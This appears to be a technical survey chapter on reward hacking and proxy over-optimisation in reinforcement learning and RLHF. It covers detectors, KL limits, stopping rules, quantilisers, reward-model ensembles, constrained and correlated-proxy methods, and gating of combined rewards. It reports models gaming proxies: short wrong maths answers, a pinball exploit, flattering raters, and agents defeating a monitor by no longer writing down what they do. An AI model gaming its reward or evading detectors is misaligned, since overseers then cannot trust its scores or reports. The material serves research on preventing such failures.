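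Published accuracy figures for detectors often come from data in which hacking is much more common than in practice. Shihab and colleagues built detectors for games and simulated robots, some of which compare the proxy with the true reward, which developers seldom have outside a simulation. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. If hacking occurred in only 1% of episodes and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of the alarms would be correct.

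Abahana used a statistical model to predict, from measurements at one stage of training, on which prompts the proxy would rise and the judge's score would fall by the next stage. Both happened in 6.6% of the test cases. The model identified 79% of these cases, but only 17% of its alarms (roughly 30 out of 180) were correct.

A second detector can make alarms more reliable. In the example with 10,000 runs, sending the 585 flagged runs to another detector with the same error rates would leave 81 affected runs and about 25 unaffected ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make independent mistakes.

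### When the detector becomes a target

A detector's alarm is itself a proxy for wrongdoing, and training against it recreates the original problem. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 hacks and developers penalise every run it flags. Training makes those 900 rarer but does not discourage the other 100. In the extreme case, the classifier misses every remaining hack, so its hit rate falls from 90% to zero. The developers see only that alarms have become rare, which looks like success. Belenky and colleagues' classifier would be especially easy to defeat, because an agent would only have to stop writing about what it was doing.

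Developers can reserve a detector for checking and never train against it, though this may not fully protect it from over-optimisation. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary evidence that training a model against one detector can make others less reliable too. Choosing the model version that scores best on the reserved detector also optimises against that detector to some extent.

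A held-out judge may share the training judge's blind spots from the start. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges also fooled the held-out gold judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. When both judges are fooled, their scores rise together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the over-optimisation.

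## Limiting how hard the proxy is pursued

A detector may miss over-optimisation or catch it too late, so developers also limit how hard a system pursues its proxy. These limits leave the proxy unchanged. Most keep the system close to behaviour that people already have some reason to trust, such as that of the starting policy or human experts.

### The price of moving away

The KL penalty introduced earlier is a common limit of this kind. Averaged over questions and answers, the objective is

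expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

If the objective subtracts β for each nat of KL divergence from the starting policy, the best policy diverges until another nat would add less than β to the expected reward. A very large β leaves the policy almost unchanged, and a β near zero allows almost pure maximisation of the reward.

The right value of β depends on the scale of the reward. For the toy assistant with three possible answers, β = 0.2 gives an average true worth of 0.79, about the best this penalty can achieve. If the developers doubled all the scores, the ranking of the answers would stay the same, but true worth would fall to 0.71 because the penalty would be half as strong relative to the scores. If they then halved β as well, true worth would fall to 0.35, about half of what it was before any optimisation. A coefficient that worked in one project may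 therefore be far too weak in another.

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths in reinforcement learning, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2B parameters each. At any given divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would wrongly conclude that the penalty had made training more efficient. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping training early would.

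The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Even in their runs without a penalty, the algorithm they used, PPO, discouraged large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which slowed the growth of the divergence. This seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, and they do not know why.

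Evidence from other settings is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found a rise and fall in direct training on comparisons, which fits the view that a KL constraint mainly determines how far along the curve a run gets. The Diplomacy agents described below are evidence that a penalty can do more when it keeps a system close to the behaviour of the people it will work with.

### What a KL limit allows

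Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL limit can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, and a rough calculation shows why. Moving a small share ε of the probability to outputs that originally had probability p increases the KL divergence by roughly ε × log(ε/p) nats and the average reward by about ε times those outputs' score. How much reward the policy can gain within the KL limit therefore depends on how quickly outputs become rarer as their scores rise.

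With standard normal errors, the log-probability of an error above 10 is about −53, and that of an error above 20 is about −204, so doubling the error nearly quadruples the penalty. With the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier example, the log-probability is −7.6 for an error above 10 and −21.4 for an error above 1,000. The policy gains a hundred times as much for less than three times the penalty, and the gain per unit of penalty is higher still for larger errors.

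A KL limit also gives little protection against errors that are fairly common from the start, such as the toy assistant's wrong answer, which has a starting probability of 2%. A policy that always gave this answer would have a divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats, so any limit above that would allow it.

### Setting the budget by the data

Developers also need to decide how many nats to allow. In the model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gain stops growing once the budget exceeds log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons. The paper therefore concludes that the budget should grow with the logarithm of M. If it grows more slowly, developers forgo improvement, and if it grows faster, they risk over-optimisation.

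If a tenth of all responses are relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.1), the formula gives 9.9 nats for 100,000 comparisons, and each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats. These figures are upper limits, and the right budget could be much smaller. The proof that gains of this order are achievable relies on comparing every pair in a small set of responses. With 100,000 comparisons, the set has only 447 responses, of which about 45 are relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of 45 takes at most log 45, or 3.8 nats. The theory therefore leaves a wide range for the same amount of data, from 3.8 to 9.9 nats.

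The law is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch. Even this use needs testing, because the paper's scaling fits cover the peak gold score, not the divergence at which it occurs.

### A rule for stopping early

Developers with a reliable held-out judge can keep the version of the policy that the judge scores highest. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that needs no such judge during training. It instead requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions that represent the proxy and the true reward, as described earlier.

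The walker in the field should stop as soon as each metre walked gains less than sin θ metres in the compass direction. A path at an angle φ to the compass direction gains cos φ metres per metre walked. The true goal's direction may be up to θ further from the path, so walking on could take the walker away from the goal once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ is less than sin θ.

The walker whose compass was off by 60 degrees would gain 0.5 metres in the compass direction for each metre along the wall. This is less than sin 60°, or 0.87, so the rule correctly stops the walker at the wall. The walker whose compass was off by only 20 degrees would slide the other way and gain 0.17 metres per metre in the compass direction. This is less than sin 20°, or 0.34, so this walker must stop too, even though each further metre would bring half a metre of northward progress. The rule stops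 this walker because the walker knows the size of the possible error but not its direction, and if the compass had been off by 20 degrees the other way, each further metre would have lost 17 centimetres of northward progress.

If the true reward lies within θ of the proxy, the rule guarantees that training stops before the true reward starts to decline. If the proxy gain per unit of movement also shrinks throughout training, the stopping point gives the best worst-case result of any policy along the path. When this second condition fails, training may stop at a worse point than necessary, but the true reward still doesn't decline. But if the developers set θ too low, the true reward can decline as much as it would without the rule.

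Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule in the same artificial environments as before, and the true reward never fell from its best value. However, using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. In about four fifths of the experiments, the true reward would not have fallen even without the rule, so stopping early could only lose reward. The losses were smaller when θ was small. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

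The researchers also suggest ways to estimate θ. Developers could base the estimate on the reward model's training method and the amount of training data, or have experts judge the true reward directly. The rule also requires estimates of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, which are resource-intensive and noisy in large environments. Developers could also collect more information about the true reward when they reach the stopping point and then continue, but the researchers have only begun to explore this.

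### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any single action can become than it is under a base distribution of trusted actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which summarised it in *New paper* (2015). The designer chooses the base distribution, which could be the actions that people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. The quantiliser ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a share q of the base probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability.

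No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If each action does some unknown amount of harm, and none does negative harm, it follows that

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

This holds even if the designer knows nothing about which actions are harmful. With q = 1, the quantiliser imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions in that distribution. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. *Explained simply quantilizers* includes a comment that treats this theorem as the important part of the work, since keeping a policy close to a safe one is already standard in RLHF.

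Suppose that an agent maintains a company's servers and that the base distribution describes the changes the company's engineers would make. If one in a million of the engineers' changes causes a serious outage, then at most one in 10,000 changes made by a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will cause one. If one in 1,000 of the engineers' changes causes an outage, the bound rises to one in ten. If one in 100 does, the bound is useless because it allows every change to cause an outage.

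The toy assistant, whose reward model scores the wrong answer highest, shows the same problem.

| q | Chance of the wrong answer | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.10 |

At q = 0.5, the quantiliser does better than best-of-n does in any row of the earlier table, because it discards almost all the mediocre answers but only doubles the chance of the wrong one. At q = 0.01, the wrong answer alone fills the top 1%, so the quantiliser always gives it.

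A quantiliser protects against very rare actions much more strongly than a KL limit does. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would let a policy take a one-in-a-million action about 38% of the time, compared with at most 0.01% for the quantiliser. The quantiliser's bound also holds when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilisers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-n sampling, which developers use, similarly caps how much more likely an answer can become. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, so it is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

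### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee covers a single decision. If the agent makes many decisions and their harms add up, total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the base level. But some harms come from combinations, as when three ordinary software changes together open a security hole. With q = 0.01, each change can become 100 times as likely, so the combination can become a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but says its approach essentially relies on assuming that costs are independent, which excludes this kind of combination.

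How well a quantiliser works also depends on its base distribution. Asking an agent only for a good-enough score would not be safe, because the agent could reach almost any target by building a powerful maximiser. A quantiliser would seldom do this if such actions were rare enough in the base distribution. But if ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects that the proxy misses, a quantiliser can favour the harmful actions over the beneficial ones. For example, the nurses who see the most patients per hour may be the ones who skip the conversations that make a visit worthwhile.

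*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the proxy and an unmeasured remainder. It considers a quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q of human demonstrations, ranked by proxy score. If the remainder is never positive and averages at least −k across the demonstrations, the quantiliser's expected true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. With k = 0.02 and q = 0.01, unmeasured harm could lower expected true performance by up to 2 points, so the quantiliser is only sure to be worthwhile if it raises the expected proxy score by more than that. If the remainder can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

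Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, so the agent trained to maximise the proxy fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely. The third task was to drive a car out of a valley. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

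The quantilisers achieved better true results than the maximiser in all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping robot task with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. Pinball was the only task that met the condition for the guarantee, and it had only 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% would be about four games, which is very little to learn from.

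### Staying close to human play

When an agent will work with strangers, a limit can keep it close to the conventions people use. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players need one another's support to advance, although only one can win outright. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from moves. An earlier agent, DORA, which learned entirely through self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly with agents other than itself in the full game.

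The researchers first trained a model to imitate people's moves. On each turn, the new agent, Diplodocus, works out a likely outcome by assuming that every player maximises

expected score − λ × KL divergence from the imitation model

A small λ produces strong play and a large one produces human-like play. Suppose one move is worth a percentage point more than another. With λ = 0.1, the player's odds of choosing the better move over the other are only about 11% higher than the imitation model's. With λ = 0.01, they are 2.7 times as high, and with λ = 0.0001 the player almost always chooses the better move.

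Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random from a range to represent people of different strengths and styles. It chooses its own move using the smallest value in the range, which is 0.0001 on every turn but the first, so the penalty restrains that choice only lightly. The penalty mainly keeps the agent's expectations of other players realistic, both during self-play training and in real games.

In a tournament of 200 games, each of four agents played 50 games against six people at a time. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an AI agent but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour to discourage them from colluding. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%. The table also gives each agent's score in a separate test with a mixture of other AI agents.

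| Agent | Score with other AI agents | Score with people | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

(The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the values of λ used in training. The ranks are based on Elo ratings and include everyone who played at least five games.)

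The advantage over DORA is clear, since the standard errors are only 3 or 4 percentage points. The evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players is weaker, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. BRBot learned to respond as well as possible to the imitation model, with no penalty on its own play. Like the negotiating agent that did worse with people, it could exploit blunders that the model made but people would not. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent. They also chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

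DNVI is a fairer test of the penalty than DORA, which never saw human games. DNVI started from the imitation model and then trained through self-play without a penalty. It scored 15% with the other AI agents, and a variant that did not let its model of likely moves change the self-play games scored 20%. Both DORA and DNVI became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, while Diplodocus-High kept its accuracy high and improved its score. Starting from human play was therefore not enough to keep an agent's predictions accurate. The penalty also seems to have done more than early stopping would, because it let the agent keep improving while still predicting human moves well.

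The tournament had only one agent in each game, so it could not show how several such agents would affect one another. Manheim's threshold model showed that limiting each agent doesn't necessarily limit their combined effect.

### The improvement given up

Limits on optimisation also block improvements that the proxy correctly identifies, because the cap that makes rare disasters unlikely applies to rare discoveries too. If engineers would think of an excellent repair only once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10,000, however highly the proxy rated it.

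Stopping too early can lose as much as over-optimisation. On the illustrative best-of-n curve described earlier, stopping at 1 nat loses a little over a third of the possible gain, as does continuing to 16 nats. Stopping near the peak would lose very little, but the developers would have to know roughly where the peak was.

If designers don't know how far a system can optimise a proxy before its true performance starts to fall, the right limit depends on how bad the results could get beyond that point. A strict limit is easier to justify for an agent that could cause a blackout than for a model that might write a bad summary.

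## Making the proxy harder to exploit

Developers can change the objective so that exploiting errors in the proxy earns less reward. This can avoid some of the loss caused by limiting optimisation.

### Several scorers instead of one

Disagreement between reward models can serve as a warning, but developers can also use it to lower the reward during training. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores for an answer:

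mean reward = (r₁ + … + r₅) / 5

worst-case reward = the lowest of r₁, …, r₅

uncertainty-weighted reward = mean − λ × variance of the scores

A made-up example with three scorers and λ = 0.5 shows the difference.

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Flawed | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

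The mean picks the flawed answer because scorer A overrates it so much. The other two rules pick the good one, but the worst-case rule can reject an excellent answer if only one scorer underrates it. If all three scorers gave the flawed answer 3.5, every rule would pick it.

These rules need scores on a common scale. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so one model's scores might all be five points higher than another's. The lowest score would then always come from the lower-scoring model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this by adding a small penalty to the reward models' training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

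Coste and colleagues trained every member of an ensemble on the same data and varied only the random seed. In best-of-n sampling, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher with an ensemble than the average for single reward models. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, it was up to about 75% higher (the abstract says 70%). With these labels, the gold score still declined when the ensemble's rewards were averaged, but not under the other two methods of combining them. These percentages compare scores at 12,500 draws, by which point the single models trained on wrong labels had passed their peak gold score, so stopping earlier would have achieved part of the same gain.

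In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards reduced the decline but did not prevent it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. Preventing the decline with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five.

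### Errors that all the scorers share

An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3B parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

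Reward models that shared their pretraining also shared more errors. When a single 3B reward model selected summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored them higher than the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores still declined in some runs, though least often with separately pretrained ensembles. There was more decline when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data.

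Some errors survived even in the most varied ensembles. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is seldom wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers stop resembling the data the reward models were trained on.

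Pretraining each model separately also takes a lot of compute. Besides the shared network with separate final layers mentioned earlier, *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute, whose members differ only in small sets of added weights. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work on added weights and averaging has used only models with the same pretraining, which are more likely to share errors.

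### Rewarding a score only up to a point

A proxy may be informative at low scores and misleading at high ones. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which the true result starts to fall the proxy point. In the version that worked best, the policy must reach this score without exceeding it, while otherwise staying as close as possible to where it started:

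minimise the KL divergence from the starting policy, subject to average score on reward i = θᵢ for every i

Here θᵢ is the proxy point for reward i. Training raises the weight on each reward when its average score is below target and lowers it when the score is above target. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

With a single reward, the ideal solution is the same as under a KL penalty with β chosen to hit the target. For the toy assistant, a target of 0.77 gives the same policy as β = 0.2, with a true worth of 0.79. A target of 0.85 would give a true worth of 0.68, no better than before training, so the method depends on an accurate target.

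Capping a reward is more useful when there are several rewards, because each can stop being informative at a different level. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a person's reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety in place of human judgement. This average rose and then fell as they maximised either reward.

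The constrained method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights when each had ten preliminary runs for choosing its settings. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Targets found by studying each reward separately also gave worse results, because the rewards were correlated and raising one affected the other.

Finding the targets requires some access to the true objective. The researchers made the search more efficient by adjusting the targets during a single run and periodically checking them against the true measure. This search sometimes settled on targets that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The researchers tested it with only two rewards. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to one learned reward model and uses a gold model to find the proxy point.

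### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* assumes that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, they might reward high average speed because commutes are usually shorter when cars move faster. The paper measures this link as the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards, over the situations and actions that a base policy produces.

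A proxy can be unsafe even when it correlates highly with true worth. The toy assistant's reward model has a correlation of r = 0.78 under the starting policy, because the wrong answer is too rare to lower it much. Yet best-of-100 sampling reduced true worth from 0.69 to 0.21.

The correlation does limit how much harm a given change of policy can do. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their average under the base policy, the true reward equals r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. A new policy that raises the proxy by P gains r × P from the first part but may lose on the remainder. The possible loss depends on how much the policy changes the frequency of each action in each situation. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence measures this change:

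χ² = sum of (new frequency)² / (base frequency), minus 1

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that

true gain ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

If the toy assistant always gave the good answer, χ² would be about 1.04, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.47 standard deviations. Always giving the wrong answer would raise the proxy twice as much, but χ² would be 49, and the formula allows a loss of up to 2.7 standard deviations, which is the assistant's actual loss in this case. Developers who maximised the bound would therefore favour the good answer over the wrong one, even if they did not know which answers the proxy scored incorrectly.

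### Measuring the situations a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* uses a somewhat simpler bound. Its training objective subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, with a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker.

The χ² penalty discourages rare behaviour much more strongly than a KL penalty. If an action's frequency rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence increases by about 0.006 nats, while χ² increases by about 1.

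The penalty also compares the situations that policies reach, whereas the usual RLHF penalty compares only the choices they make in each situation. Suppose a base driving policy makes 1,000 decisions on a journey and takes the first motorway exit 1% of the time. A new policy that always takes this exit but otherwise drives the same way differs in only one decision, so its KL divergence from the base policy averages less than 0.005 nats per decision. But it spends most of the journey on roads the base policy seldom used, where the proxy may no longer track the true reward.

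The researchers tested penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF. In each setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty lowered the true reward. Penalising changes in the situations reached gave a higher true reward than penalising changes in actions. In some settings, the researchers struggled to find any penalty on actions that prevented reward hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. The χ² version of the penalty was less sensitive to the strength chosen than the KL version, and often achieved a higher true reward.

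The penalty needs an additional network to estimate how far apart the two policies are. It also relies on a base policy that already behaves acceptably, since the guarantee covers only improvement over that policy.

### Training against the worst case

Liu and colleagues maximise the lower bound directly, which amounts to training against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and a chosen r. A lower r makes the policy more cautious. The correlation gives no information about regions the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so the guarantee excludes policies that go there.

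A variant of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Designers can then see which features matter most in the worst case, and so where the policy is most vulnerable.

Across five simulated environments, both versions had better worst-case results than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, as expected, since they optimise for the worst case. They also achieved higher and less variable rewards on average over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. The guarantee still depends on r. If the real correlation is lower than the designers assume, the true reward can fall below the bound, and estimating r requires some measurement of the true reward.

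### Fresh labels on new outputs

None of these methods gives the reward model new information about the answers it misjudges. Developers can provide that information by having people compare the trained policy's outputs and then retraining the reward model on those comparisons. About 20 in a thousand of the toy assistant's starting answers are wrong, compared with about 280 in a thousand of those selected by best-of-16. Comparisons of the selected answers therefore give the reward model far more evidence that such answers are bad, provided that raters can recognise the wrong ones.

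Fresh labels can help even before optimisation begins. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the answers in preference data generally come from a different model than the one developers are about to train, so the reward model may not have been trained on answers like the ones it will score.

Gao and colleagues' untested formula for repeated rounds implies diminishing returns if the total distance from the starting policy stays fixed. With the illustrative values used earlier (α = 1 and β = 0.5) and a divergence of 7.4 nats, it gives the following gains.

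| Rounds of labelling | Predicted gain in true score | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 0.52 |

The formula assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the last, which is probably optimistic. Raters may make more mistakes once the obvious faults are gone, and they may again reward a policy that has learned to flatter or mislead them.

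Repeated labelling could also be combined with an ensemble of reward models. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training, and they leave open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep retraining the reward models.

### When adding rewards creates a shortcut

Developers often train a model on a fixed weighted sum of several rewards. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that this sum can mislead even if each reward measures something worthwhile. They trained models on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, neatly formatted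 wrong answers, which earned two points out of three.

After this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three sets of maths problems fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. DeepSeek-Math-7B, however, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same fixed weights.

Yuan and colleagues increase the weight on rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. This raised accuracy to 60.7% for Qwen and 18.6% for DeepSeek-Math. However, Qwen followed the required format only 70% of the time, compared with 94% under fixed weights, so the method suits developers who care more about correct answers than about format.

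Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Reward Hacking* why training on several rewards can favour the easier one. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and one for a brief answer. A quick guess is always brief and is right 10% of the time, so it averages 1.1 points. A worked solution is right 91% of the time but brief only 10% of the time, so it averages 1.01. Training on the sum therefore favours guessing over the far more accurate worked solution.

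Li and colleagues prove this for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when only one is achieved. In their idealised version of a common training algorithm, the model ends up guessing even if it starts out mostly solving the problems. In one simulation, the true reward rose and then fell as guessing replaced solving. Each reward accurately measured what it was meant to measure, so the decline came entirely from how the two were combined.

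Their remedy, called gating, gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. The guess then earns 0.2 points on average, while the worked solution still earns 1.01. Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts with gating, compared with 22.0% with a simple sum. Gating also made responses 44% shorter than rewarding correctness alone.

Reducing the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Constrained combinations also greatly reduced accuracy, so Moskovitz and colleagues' success with two rewards may not carry over to other tasks.

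Gating requires developers to decide which reward should come first. Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the policy least, because easily exploited rewards tend to cause large changes. When they used this method, it led them to choose correctness in all their tests. But the method is a rule of thumb, and gating cannot correct errors in the main reward.

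### What the methods assume and cost

| Method | Main assumption | Main extra cost | How researchers judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | The scorers make different mistakes | Training and running several reward models | Gold model, larger reward model or language-model judge |
| Constrained RLHF | Developers can find where each reward stops being informative | Preliminary runs and checks against the true objective | Automatic measures of text |
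| Correlated proxies and the robust version | The base policy is acceptable and r is roughly known | A network that compares the two policies | Mostly simulations with a known true reward |
| Fresh labels | Raters can recognise the new errors | New human judgements in every round | Prediction from a fitted law |
| Gating | The main reward is accurate | Short trial runs on each reward | Checks of maths answers and programs |

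People did not judge the final outputs in the ensemble and constrained RLHF experiments, although Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences. Users could therefore see smaller gains, or none. The evidence on adding rewards is more direct in this respect, because a maths answer can be checked without a gold model.

Most of these methods were also designed for a single learner and a fixed scorer. An ensemble trained on the same raters' judgements learns any bias the answers induced in those raters, so its members may all score a flattering answer highly. When several agents learn at once, changes in the others can put an agent in unfamiliar situations even if its own policy stays the same. A correlation measured before those changes may then no longer hold, and a penalty on one agent's policy cannot prevent this.
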